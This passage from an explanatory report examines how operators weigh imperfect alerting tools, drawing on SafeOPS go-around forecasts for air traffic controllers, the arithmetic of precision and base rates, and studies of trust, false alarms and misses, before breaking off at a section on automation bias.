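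### When the operator and the employer have different costs

The cost of a missed event, M, can be very different for the operator and the employer. For the busy operator and the alert with p = 0.05, ignoring the alert costs the operator 5 on average, while checking costs 8. But if a missed event would cost the employer 1,000, ignoring the alert costs the employer 50 on average, so the employer would want the operator to check.

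*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. A worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system and then decide how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. When the worker catches an error, they redo the task by hand and may still get it wrong. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort involved. The employer gains or loses more from the outcome but bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort, so catching an extra error is worth more to the employer than to the worker.

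The paper's default values can illustrate the conflict. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who bears 30% of the worker's cost. Suppose that doing the task by hand costs this worker 2.5 units, and that a full check costs 1 unit but catches only 23% of the AI's errors. The model then gives these values:

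| Way of working | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| AI with no check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI with a full check | 71% | 2.7 | 6.1 |

The worker does best by delegating without checking, which is the worst of the three options for the employer. This can happen even when nobody is mistaken about the AI or shows automation bias.

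In the basic model, workers delegate either everything or nothing, so a small change in their ability or the AI's quality can make them switch abruptly from one to the other. A better AI can lower the quality of the work if it leads someone who is poor at checking to stop working by hand. Better checking skills can also do harm if they lead a worker to delegate before those skills are good enough to make up for the AI's errors. A tight time limit can rule out both manual work and thorough checking. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much.

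Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities using data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got every finding right in 45% of cases alone and 39% with the AI's help, a difference of two X-rays. The AI alone got every finding right in 37%. Average reading time fell from 173 to 117 seconds with the AI's help. They present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

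In the alarm experiments, however, many students checked more than their own points justified, much as an employer worried about missed events might want. But the experiments were short, and the model may better describe people who have used a tool for years and have other work waiting.

Employers can narrow the gap by giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success, or by rewarding checking where they can observe it. In the model, rewards for checking lead more workers to check what they delegate. How much this helps depends on the worker's skill, because someone who rarely spots errors will still miss most of them after a longer look.

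## Why do accurate tools still give false alarms?

Whether to follow, check or ignore an alert depends largely on the tool's precision, which is the share of its alerts that are correct. A tool can be very good at telling events from non-events and still have low precision, because precision also depends on how often events happen. When events are rare, nearly all the cases a tool examines are non-events, and a small error rate on those can produce more false alarms than there are real events.

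Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that often only a small proportion of a detector's warnings indicate real danger, even if the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) looked at systems that warn drivers of an imminent crash. Reliable, cheap radar and accurate detection algorithms were becoming available, but perfect detection was still hard to achieve. Since crashes are rare, even a few errors per thousand harmless encounters can make most warnings false.

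### From base rate to precision

SafeOPS, a European research project, has real figures for this arithmetic. It developed the go-around forecasts that nine controllers discussed with Humm and Abate. A go-around is hardest to handle when another aircraft has just taken off from the same runway, because both may climb into the same airspace. The pilots are busy flying, so they may not tell the tower until tens of seconds after the go-around has begun. The forecasts were meant to give controllers earlier notice.

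The project's model used weather reports and each aircraft's speed, height and position. At one airport, about 35 of every 10,000 approaches ended in a go-around. The model caught about 15 of those 35 and raised about 2 false alarms.

Of the 10,000 landings, 35 involve a real event, so the base rate is 0.35%. The tool flags 15 of those 35 events, which is a recall of 43%. It also flags 2 of the 9,965 uneventful landings, which is a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. Of its 17 alerts, 15 are correct, which is a precision of 88% (90% before the counts are rounded).

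Precision follows from the other three figures. The base rate times recall gives the share of all approaches that produce a correct alert. The share of approaches that end in a landing, times the false-alarm rate, gives the share that produce a false one. Precision is the correct alerts divided by all alerts:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

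At this airport, correct alerts occur on 0.0035 × 0.43, or about 0.0015, of all approaches, and false alerts occur on 0.9965 × 0.0002, or about 0.0002. Alerts of both kinds therefore occur on about 0.0017 of approaches, and the share that are correct is 0.0015 / 0.0017, or 88% again.

People also use "false alarm rate" loosely for the share of alerts that are false, which is a very different number. For this model, 0.02% of landings set off an alert, and 12% of those alerts are false.

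### A looser threshold

The tool gives an alert when the model's estimated probability of a go-around passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more go-arounds but also flags more ordinary landings. Suppose, using invented rates, that a lower threshold caught 80% of the 35 go-arounds and flagged 2% of the 9,965 landings. The tool would be right about 98% of landings but would still give about 199 false alarms, so only 28 of its 227 alerts, or 12%, would be right.

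| Setting | Go-arounds caught | Go-arounds missed | False alarms | Precision | Approaches classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (SafeOPS) | 15 | 20 | 2 | 88% | 99.78% |
| Loose (invented) | 28 | 7 | 199 | 12% | 97.94% |
| No alerts at all | 0 | 35 | 0 | – | 99.65% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A tool that never gives an alert is useless, yet it classifies 99.65% of approaches correctly, more than the loose setting does.

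Testing a tool on equal numbers of events and non-events can also overstate its precision. With 100 go-arounds and 100 landings, the loose setting would give 80 correct alerts and 2 false ones, a precision of 98%. At the airport, precision drops to 12% because landings outnumber go-arounds by about 285 to 1. Precision can also change from day to day even if the tool does not. If bad weather raised the base rate of go-arounds tenfold, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the loose setting would give 280 correct alerts and 193 false ones per 10,000 approaches, a precision of 59%.

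Moving from the strict setting to the loose one detects 13 more go-arounds but adds 197 false alarms, about 15 for each extra go-around detected. If controllers acted on every alert, the loose setting would be better only if being unprepared for a go-around were more than 15 times as bad as preparing for one that never comes.

The strict setting misses more than half of all go-arounds, so the absence of an alert lowers the chance of a go-around only from 0.35% to about 0.20%. Beller, Kurth and colleagues (2022), in *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept*, therefore warn controllers not to treat the absence of an alert as a forecast of a landing, or use it when deciding whether to let another aircraft take off.

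Moving the threshold only exchanges false alarms for misses, so reducing both requires better evidence. For half of its alarms to be correct, a tool that catches 28 go-arounds could flag only 28 ordinary landings, or 0.28% of them. SafeOPS had public position broadcasts about every 10 seconds and weather reports every 20 minutes. The model could at best use these data to predict go-arounds that pilots start because of how the approach is going, not those that a controller orders. More frequent radar data might help, but some go-arounds have causes that arise too late for any tool to predict them.

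### The price of earlier warning

An early alert gives controllers more options but is usually based on weaker evidence. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones describes the same tradeoff in car collision warnings. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the hazard has since gone away.

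The SafeOPS data from Munich airport quantify this conflict. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues) reports 646 go-arounds in 227,044 approaches, or 28.5 per 10,000. The model made separate forecasts when an aircraft was 2, 4 and 6 nautical miles from the runway, and the 2022 report adds figures for 8 miles.

| Distance from the runway | Recall | Precision | Go-arounds caught per 10,000 approaches | Time before the go-around |
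|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 34% | 88% | 9.7 | 29 seconds |
| 4 miles | 21% | 87% | 6.0 | 83 seconds |
| 6 miles | 8% | 91% | 2.2 | 136 seconds |
| 8 miles | 5% | 70% | 1.5 | 189 seconds |

The times are rough estimates for an aircraft that flies at 135 knots and breaks off its approach 0.9 miles from the runway.

Precision stays close to 90% out to 6 miles because the project tuned the model that way. Beller and colleagues explain that controllers clearly wanted to avoid nuisance alerts and worried much less about misses. Warning earlier therefore mainly lowers recall, and at 6 miles the model misses more than nine go-arounds in ten. If the project had insisted on catching a third of go-arounds at every distance, earlier warnings would probably have brought more false alarms instead.

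The precision figures for the longer distances are based on very few alerts. The Munich percentages are consistent with a test set of 129 go-arounds, a fifth of the total. If that was the test set, the 91% precision at 6 miles comes from 10 correct alerts and 1 false one, and one more false alarm would have lowered it to 83%. The fall in recall is more reliable, from 44 go-arounds caught at 2 miles to 10 at 6 miles.

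Recall fell less steeply at the first airport, from 40% at 2 miles to 21% at 6 miles, but precision at 6 miles was only 78%. These figures come from a later version of the model, which caught 25% of go-arounds at 4 miles. The earlier version caught 15 out of 35 (43%) at the same distance, so the earlier result may have overstated the model's performance.

### What the nine controllers asked for

Humm and Abate showed the controllers animations of the tool on a radar screen and asked how it should present its forecasts. All nine were satisfied with an aircraft's symbol and call sign changing colour. Six preferred to be warned only above a fixed threshold, typically a 90% chance or higher, with no percentage on the screen. Two said they understood the percentage, and one liked being able to watch it change. Four worried that a number next to the call sign might look like part of it.

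The controllers also disagreed about whether the tool should give reasons for its forecast. Two wanted it to show the cause, while four said that reading a reason would take too long at that point in the approach. Seven would accept extra details only on request, for example by clicking on the aircraft.

Seven said that how often they used the tool would depend on its reliability. They would find inaccurate forecasts distracting and want to be able to switch the tool off. The interviews were open discussions in which not everyone answered the same questions, so the counts are only a rough guide to opinion.

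The controllers had practical reasons to prefer misses to false alarms. If the tool missed a go-around, it would surprise them, as go-arounds do now. A false alarm would not endanger anyone either, but it might make them hold back a departure unnecessarily. A strict threshold also saves them checking, because if the model's probabilities are accurate, warnings that appear only at 90% or above are right at least nine times out of ten on average.

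The controllers also wanted the warning as early as possible. They usually first look at an arriving aircraft's label when it is 8 to 10 miles out, and they considered 4 miles close to the latest point at which they could change their plans. The prototype could not give warnings that were both early and accurate. At 8 miles in Munich, it caught about one in 18 go-arounds, and three in ten of its alerts were false. Humm and Abate recommend prioritizing accuracy over early warning.

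Weak warnings might also be hard to disregard. Humm and Abate asked what controllers would do if the tool put the chance of a go-around at 50% or less. They would hold the departure until the arriving aircraft had landed or gone around, much as they would if the chance were near 100%, except that in good visibility, with two aircraft of the same weight class, they might let the departure go and watch closely. If controllers really behaved this way, a lower threshold would delay many departures even if nobody believed the alerts.

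### What controllers did with the forecasts

Beller and colleagues then had five controllers work through a simple simulation of a busy Munich runway in poor visibility. One aircraft was on approach, and another was waiting to take off before the first one landed. The controller watched a simulated radar screen and instructed a person who steered both aircraft. In some runs the arriving aircraft landed, and in others it broke off its approach 0.9 miles from the runway to go around. The standard routes for the departure and the go-around conflicted.

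Without a forecast, a go-around took six coordinating actions (clearances, instructions to pilots and calls to other controllers). Three came after the go-around had begun, with both aircraft in the air. The controller turned one aircraft, told the other to continue straight ahead and informed the controller of the neighbouring airspace. Even so, the aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other at almost the same altitude. The rules require them to be at least 3 nautical miles apart horizontally or 300 metres apart vertically.

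A forecast at 2 miles changed nothing, because the controller had already cleared the departing aircraft for take-off. At 4 miles, the departing aircraft was usually on the runway but not yet cleared for take-off. The controllers kept it there and, because it was blocking the runway, ordered the arriving aircraft to go around. They let the departing aircraft take off once the arriving one had turned away. At 6 miles, they kept the departing aircraft off the runway and cleared the arriving one to land. If the arriving aircraft went around, the departing one took off after it.

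| Forecast | Actions when the aircraft was going to go around | Actions when it was going to land | Capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | None |
| At 2 miles | 6 | 3 | None |
| At 4 miles | 4 | 4 | One landing if the forecast is false |
| At 6 miles | 5 | 3 | One departure slot, whether the forecast is true or false |

True forecasts at 4 and 6 miles made the situation safer. The aircraft stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically whenever they were within 3 miles of each other, and the number of actions with both aircraft in the air fell from three to one. In the 2022 report, every row has three more actions, which leaves the differences unchanged, but the number of actions after the go-around began fell less at 4 miles, from three to two.

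Only the false forecast at 4 miles added to the controller's actions. Beller states more generally in *Impact Evaluation of an Ai-driven Decision Support Tool* that false predictions raise both overall and peak workload, but the simulation found no increase at 2 or 6 miles. At 6 miles, however, even a correct forecast lost a departure slot.

The tactic at 4 miles also hides the tool's errors, because the arriving aircraft has to go around whether or not the forecast was right. If the airport counted every go-around after an alert as a success, the tool's recorded precision would be too high.

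### Weighing true forecasts against false ones

At 4 miles, a true forecast saves two actions and a false one adds one. With a precision of 87%, Beller and colleagues calculate an average saving of 1.61 actions per alert. The total saving is tiny because alerts are rare. Even if every approach in Munich matched the simulated situation, the tool would save about 11 of the around 30,000 actions needed for 10,000 approaches. The tool helps mostly by moving work away from the minute when two aircraft are climbing close together.

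The loose threshold would turn this small saving into a loss. If controllers used the 4-mile tactic for every alert, the 28 correct alerts would save 56 actions, but the 199 false ones would add 199. More seriously, controllers would order 199 aircraft to go around that would otherwise have landed. Go-arounds per 10,000 approaches would rise from 35 to 234, of which 28 would be handled more safely.

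*From Prediction to Decision Support*, a summary of SafeOPS on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website, describes the capacity lost to false predictions as negligible compared with the expected overall growth in capacity. This is plausible for the strict threshold, which in Munich would cause only about one false alarm per 11,000 approaches at 4 miles. But the project did not estimate the costs, and Beller and colleagues do not say what ratio of true to false predictions would be acceptable. The figure for false predictions also excludes the departure slots that correct predictions use up at 6 miles.

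Counting actions is a poor measure of mental workload. Operators can decide whether a forecast is believable without giving a pilot any instruction, so the count leaves out the plausibility check. The simulation had no workload questionnaire or secondary task that might have captured it.

### Scripted forecasts and a larger simulation

The simulation used scripted forecasts instead of running the prediction model. The controllers knew beforehand whether the aircraft would go around, and the researchers assumed that the controllers were willing to use the forecasts. The runs therefore show what controllers can do with a forecast, but not whether they would believe, check or ignore one on a real shift.

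The situation was also narrow, with only two aircraft, fixed weights and speeds, and traffic dense enough for a departure between every two landings. According to the controllers, poor visibility occurs in Munich only about 20% to 25% of the time. In good visibility they would mostly keep the aircraft apart by eye, as they do now, and use the forecast only as background information.

A few workshops also could not measure how trust in the tool changes over time. Munich had roughly one go-around a day during the nearly two years of data. At 4 miles, the tool would have given the whole airport a correct alert about every five days and a false alarm about once a month. An individual controller would see far fewer alerts and might need years to learn from experience how reliable they are.

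*Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024) examined the new procedure over a wider range of conditions. It used subset simulation, which estimates the probability of rare events without an impractical number of random trials. The results confirmed that the procedure could keep aircraft further apart and prevent losses of separation when the model predicts a go-around. This strengthens the safety case for acting on a correct forecast, but the study did not test how controllers would respond after several false ones.

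## How do false alarms and misses change operators' trust?

An operator who has acted on a false forecast may give less weight to the next one. Researchers usually explain this as a loss of trust. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that another person or a machine will help somebody reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. This attitude doesn't always match compliance and reliance, which are behaviours. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but follow it because the rules require it.

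### How trust falls and recovers

In an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Their trust fell when a fault occurred and then recovered slowly. Lee and Moray modelled trust with an equation in which current trust depends partly on earlier trust, so a single fault still affects it several trials later.

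In a simplified example with invented numbers, trust normally stands at 8 on a ten-point scale, a fault lowers it by 4 points, and 60% of any shortfall remains after each trial without a fault. Trust drops to 4 after a fault and then climbs to 5.6, 6.6 and 7.1 over the next three trials, so it is still below 8 even though the equipment has worked perfectly since the fault.

It can be reasonable for trust to recover slowly after an error. Suppose an operator thinks a new tool is equally likely to be a good one, wrong in 2% of cases, or a poor one, wrong in 20%. The poor tool is ten times as likely to make an error, so one error moves the odds from even to 10 to 1 that the tool is poor. The good tool is only about 1.2 times as likely to give a correct output (98% against 80%), so the operator would have to see 12 correct outputs in a row before the tool again seemed at least as likely to be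 good as poor.

Trust also affects how much evidence an operator collects. Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators used automation they trusted, did the work by hand when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. A trusting operator may therefore overlook errors, and one who has gone back to manual control may not notice that the machine is working well again. Lee and Moray add that the choice between automatic and manual control depends on self-confidence, so two people who trust a controller equally may act differently because one feels surer of doing the job by hand.

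Ideally, operators' trust would match what the tool can do. Lee and See call this match calibration, and they call trust that exceeds the tool's ability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when ability changes. An operator who trusts a tool that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function, time or situation rather than to the tool as a whole. An operator with high specificity could trust a conflict alert for two aircraft in level flight but doubt it whenever one is about to level off.

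### Meyer's claim about the two kinds of error

High specificity would also mean that an operator can trust a tool's alarms without trusting its silence, or the other way round. Meyer argued in 2001 and 2004 that false alarms lower compliance, because they make an alarm weaker evidence of a real event, while misses lower reliance, because they make silence weaker evidence that all is well. If a tool gives false alarms but never misses an event, its operator should check the alarms and do other work in between. If it misses events but never gives a false alarm, the operator should act on every alarm at once and watch the raw data the rest of the time.

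In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two effects are separate. They paid 32 students to do two jobs at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place. They also watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when its value left a safe range that changed every 30 seconds. After some practice, each student did 80 trials, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

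One group had no aid, and the other three each had a voice alarm. One alarm was always right. The other two were each right in 60% of trials, but one gave 32 false alarms and no misses, while the other had 32 misses and no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and after each trial they saw on the screen whether their own answer had been correct.

| Group | Alarms that were right | Silent trials with no failure | Response time to a true alarm | Detection score |
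|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | 0.91 seconds (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Misses only | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| False alarms only | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |

Misses affected behaviour much as Meyer's claim predicts. Students whose aid missed failures answered alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid, so their compliance had not suffered. But they watched the gauge when the aid was silent, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. Watching the gauge took attention away from the joystick. Their average tracking error in the seconds before any alarm or failure was 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none.

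False alarms slowed responses, as Meyer would expect, but they also harmed tracking. The average tracking error in that group was 243, again in the seconds before any alarm. These students had no need to look at the gauge while the alarm was silent, because their aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance and are worse than misses overall. That ranking comes mainly from the gauge task, since the difference in tracking error between the false-alarm group (243) and the miss group (182) was not statistically significant, and each group had only seven or eight people.

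Dixon and colleagues consider three explanations. The first, which involves trust, is that false alarms are conspicuous and annoying, so people come to see the aid as error-prone in general and stop distinguishing between its alarms and its silence. The second is that the number of interruptions may itself have been disruptive, since the group with false alarms heard 72 alarms, against 40 with the perfect aid and 8 with the aid that missed failures. The third is that the students may have looked at the gauge early so that they would be ready to judge the next alarm.

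Looking at the gauge early would have been sensible in this experiment. An alarm sounded in nine trials out of ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and almost half of the alarms were false. A student who looked early may have been preparing a plausibility check, without doubting the silence. Dixon and colleagues object that these students responded more slowly, but the students might have been slower still without the early look. Dixon and colleagues also found the same tracking problem in trials with no alarm, but each student had only eight of these and could not know in advance that no alarm was coming. In a control room with two alarms a shift, an operator would have much less reason to prepare like this.

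Other evidence is mixed on how false alarms affect pilots' other tasks. In an earlier experiment with a simulated drone, which Dixon and colleagues describe, eye tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention towards the raw data and away from other tasks. But Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that when a cockpit traffic alert became more prone to false alarms, pilots complied less yet did better at their other task. One possible explanation is that loosening an alert's threshold reduces misses as well as adding false alarms. Pilots may then gain more from not having to watch the traffic display than they lose to interruptions.

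### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

Both faulty aids in the gauge experiment were right 60% of the time, and students who used either one were worse at detecting failures, on average, than students with no aid. In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon proposed a general threshold of about 70%. Aids that were right less often than that tended to make performance worse than having no aid. These percentages measure reliability, the share of all cases, both events and non-events, that an aid gets right.

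Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, describe how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the 70% figure. They collected 16 studies that compared people with an imperfect aid to people with none, which gave 35 comparisons. Each comparison scored 1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if it made performance significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 because the study had tested several levels of reliability and the results also differed between those levels. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line through the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

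Scoring by significance loses a lot of information. A large benefit in a small study can score 0, while a trivial benefit in a big study scores 1. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with effect sizes, which express the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because these lacked a proper comparison with unaided work, and added three others. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line was:

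effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The fitted line relating effect size to reliability crosses zero at 65% reliability, which is close to the earlier figure, but the estimate is imprecise. When Rein and colleagues drew a million random resamples from their data, the 95% interval for the crossing point ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effect size, and 13% after they excluded two extreme results from a single study.

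The more serious problem is that only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one is the gauge experiment. Without these two studies, the line would have no crossing point, because every aid in the other studies either helped or made no difference. The threshold therefore depends heavily on results from a few dozen people who watched gauges while tracking a target or flying a simulated drone.

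The studies in the reanalysis also show how much the task matters. In the gauge experiment, the false-alarm aid caught every failure and 56% of its alarms were right, but it lowered performance by more than two standard deviations. In a study by Lehto and colleagues, an aid for drivers also caught every event with 56% of its alarms right, and it raised performance by about one standard deviation. The drivers' aid gave false alarms on fewer non-events (47% against 80%), and the drivers had only one task. In a study by Rovira and Parasuraman, certified air traffic controllers did better with an aid that gave false alarms but missed nothing than with no aid. An aid that missed conflicts but gave no false alarms made almost no difference. That aid was also less reliable overall (67% against 75%), so the comparison doesn't settle which error is worse, but it doesn't support the ranking from the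 gauge experiment.

Reliability is also hard to measure outside the laboratory, where non-events can inflate it, as they did for the go-around forecasts. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the FAA's conflict probe, a program that checks up to 20 minutes ahead for aircraft on course to lose separation. The probe's reliability was above 72%, the top of their interval, when they counted every harmless pair of aircraft it correctly did not flag, and below 39%, the bottom, when they counted none. Precision avoids this problem, but across the studies they found no dependable relationship between precision and the benefit of an aid.

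So a manager can't use 70% as a pass mark. A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that people often keep using a poor aid for too long. Wickens and Colcombe note that people depend on an aid less as its reliability falls, but that below about 75% they may keep depending on it even when they would do better to ignore it.

### The cry-wolf effect

In the cry-wolf effect, people respond late, or not at all, to true alerts because earlier ones were false. Laboratory studies have found the delay many times. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which people responded to warnings more slowly once false alarms occurred. Rumors that the false alarm rate was lower than it really was counteracted the delay, so people's expectations of a tool can evidently matter as much as its actual performance.

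People who respond slowly to an alarm may still take it seriously. In the gauge experiment, false alarms slowed the students' responses to true alarms by about 1.3 seconds, but the students still reported 93% of the true failures. Dixon and colleagues think the students were double-checking the gauge before they agreed with the alarm. That delay could be disastrous for a driver about to hit the car in front, but it is probably acceptable for a controller who has 20 seconds or more before two aircraft lose separation, if it avoids an unnecessary instruction.

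Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect in real operations in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. They examined radar and alert records for 495 conflict alerts in US en-route airspace to determine whether each alert was true, whether the controller responded and how quickly. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but they found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers in those centres responded more slowly. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers 497 alerts from five facilities and also reports that a higher false alert rate was not associated with more losses of separation.

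The share of false alarms was almost the same in the gauge experiment, at 44%, so it can't explain the different results. The controllers had the advantage of already knowing the traffic, and they often dealt with a problem by changing an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. The students had to start their check by reading an awkward gauge. There may also have been small delays in the controllers' responses that the records could not show. Wickens and colleagues had to infer responses from changes in flight paths, and an aircraft takes time to turn after the controller has spoken.

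With only five facilities, their study could easily have missed a moderate link between false alerts and slow responses. Even where false alerts were most common, about four alerts in ten were true, so a controller had good reason to look at each one. The West African controllers whom Diack and colleagues surveyed had much less reason, since nearly all their alerts were false, and some said they just inhibit the false ones. The US controllers relied on the system more but complied with its alerts less when a conflict was hard to visualise, which is when controllers most need help and find it hardest to check.

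Other FAA research also found many unanswered alerts and little harm from them. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route airspace and 44% around airports were nuisance alerts. They based this on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. These rates can't show that controllers were right to ignore alerts, because a lack of response counted towards classing an alert as a nuisance. UXPA Magazine's *Safer Skies*, an account of FAA research on the same kinds of alert, provides a more independent test by reporting that none of the unanswered alerts led to a violation of the separation rules. But violations are rare, so even a harmful habit of ignoring alerts might not produce one in a limited sample.

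Wickens and colleagues conclude that the conflict alert algorithm needs no substantial change, except perhaps to help with conflicts that are hard to visualise. The FAA has nevertheless kept trying to reduce nuisance alerts, especially around airports. The FAA bulletin *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation of a conflict alert that doesn't look as far ahead. Controllers still have to deal with all the false alerts, even if they never miss a true one.

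### Eight controllers and a less reliable probe

An experiment could show more than records can, because researchers can change a tool's reliability while keeping everything else the same. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, planned to do this with the FAA's conflict probe. Eight experienced controllers each worked twelve 50-minute runs of simulated traffic, with five planned levels of alert reliability. A software fault kept the main alert settings the same in every run, and the researchers discovered it only when they analysed the data. They could still use six of the twelve runs to compare an older version of the algorithm with an improved one, radar data with and without noise, and alerts on the main radar screen with alerts only on a second screen beside it.

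The controllers hardly used the second screen. When the alerts also appeared on the main screen, controllers who had given a poor altitude instruction corrected it in less than half the time. The controllers rated the probe as more useful there, although it was less reliable than the version in service. They complained of nuisance alerts and distraction only when the main screen showed the older algorithm's alerts. The older algorithm also showed yellow warnings for less certain conflicts, while the improved version showed only red ones, so the controllers may simply have preferred fewer alerts.

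The controllers' stated trust in the probe did not depend on the algorithm or the screen. This is weak evidence that trust was unaffected, because they nearly always said they were prepared to trust it, which left almost no room for a difference. Their behaviour is more informative. Another display error gave some alerts the wrong colour, so pairs of aircraft at clearly different altitudes looked like urgent conflicts. The controllers seem to have learned early on to disregard these alerts, and in the replays the researchers saw little or no sign of anyone acting on a clearly false one. That looks like high specificity, since the controllers discounted one recognisable kind of alert and kept using the rest.

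The controllers also perceived misses where the probe had worked correctly. One of them, looking at two aircraft that would pass about 6 nautical miles apart, asked, "How are you two not red?" The required separation is 5 miles, so no red alert was due, and the yellow alert was on the second screen, where the controller wasn't looking. Several others wanted warnings of such near-conflicts, but the distances they suggested ranged from 5.5 to 8 miles. Operators judge a tool by their own standard of what deserves a warning, so they can see a miss where the tool worked as designed.

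### Why errors on easy cases cost more trust

Operators also judge a tool by which cases it gets wrong. In studies by Madhavan and colleagues in 2004 and 2006, people searched displays for a target with the help of an imperfect aid. When the aid missed targets that were easy to see, people trusted their own ability over the aid's, even in complex displays where the aid was right. When it missed only targets that were hard to see, the opposite happened. False alarms on objects that nobody would mistake for a target lowered trust similarly.

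People and machines often have difficulty with different cases, so an error that looks obvious to an operator may not be a good reason to distrust a machine's other results. It would be a good reason to doubt a colleague, because someone who can't spot an obvious target is unlikely to be good at finding a hidden one. In baggage screening, for example, trained people are fairly good at recognising a complete bomb with its wires and detonator, while automatic systems are better at detecting explosive material on its own. A screener who sees a machine mark a pair of socks as a weapon therefore learns little about how well it detects explosives.

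*Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of such errors with 120 psychology students. Each student looked at X-ray images of 256 bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife, and decided whether each bag was safe. An aid drew a red frame around any object it classified as a weapon. When the aid was wrong, some students saw a frame around an object shaped like a weapon, such as a roller support that resembled a gun, and others saw one around a quite different object, such as a plastic box. The aid was right about 72% of the time for half the students and 91% for the rest.

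Students whose false cues looked plausible had an average detection score of 2.14, worse than the 2.57 for those whose false cues looked implausible. Raising the aid's reliability from 72% to 91% made a smaller difference, increasing the score from 2.23 to 2.48. So the plausibility of the false alarms mattered more than their number, even though the two kinds of false cue were not very different in plausibility. In a pilot test, other people had rated the plausible ones at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the implausible ones at 0.25.

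Students accepted 79% of the aid's cues when the false ones were plausible and 70% when they were implausible. Much of this difference may reflect successful checking rather than distrust. Averaged over the two levels of reliability, about 81% of the cues were correct, so a student who judged every bag perfectly would have accepted about 81% of them. Students who saw implausible false cues accepted fewer than that, so they must have rejected some correct cues too. The overall rates don't show whether they did so more often than the other group, which would indicate that implausible false cues had reduced trust in correct ones.

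Trust ratings on the questionnaire showed no such damage. They averaged close to 4 on a seven-point scale, and neither the plausibility of the false cues nor the reliability of the aid changed them significantly. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the students may have known that machine vision differs from human vision, so the aid's odd mistakes didn't surprise them. Each student also saw only one version of the aid, so they couldn't compare it with a better or worse one, and they rated it only once, at the end.

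The students noticed some of the difference in reliability between the aids, but they underestimated both. On average, they thought the 91% aid was right about 71% of the time and the 72% aid about 62%. They perceived a difference of nine percentage points when the real one was 19, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. Perhaps errors stand out more when they are rare. Half of the students had read a short explanation that the aid can mistake harmless objects for similar-looking weapons. The explanation did not improve their detection, trust or estimates, and it made them slower to confirm a weapon that was there (1.59 seconds instead of 1.37).

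Chavaillaz and colleagues point out that as a detection algorithm improves, it should stop marking socks and plastic boxes, and the remaining false alarms will be for objects that really look like weapons. Operators will then face fewer errors, but those errors will be harder to recognise and easier to accept.

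## Why do operators accept wrong outputs?

A plausible false alarm is easy to accept, but people also accept outputs that other information on the same screen contradicts. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong output, for example by turning an aircraft because of a false conflict alert. In an omission error, the operator misses an event because the tool did not flag it.

Neither error proves automation bias on its own, because people also misread gauges and overlook events when they work without a tool. Researchers therefore need to compare people who have the tool with people who do the same job without it.

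### The first experiments

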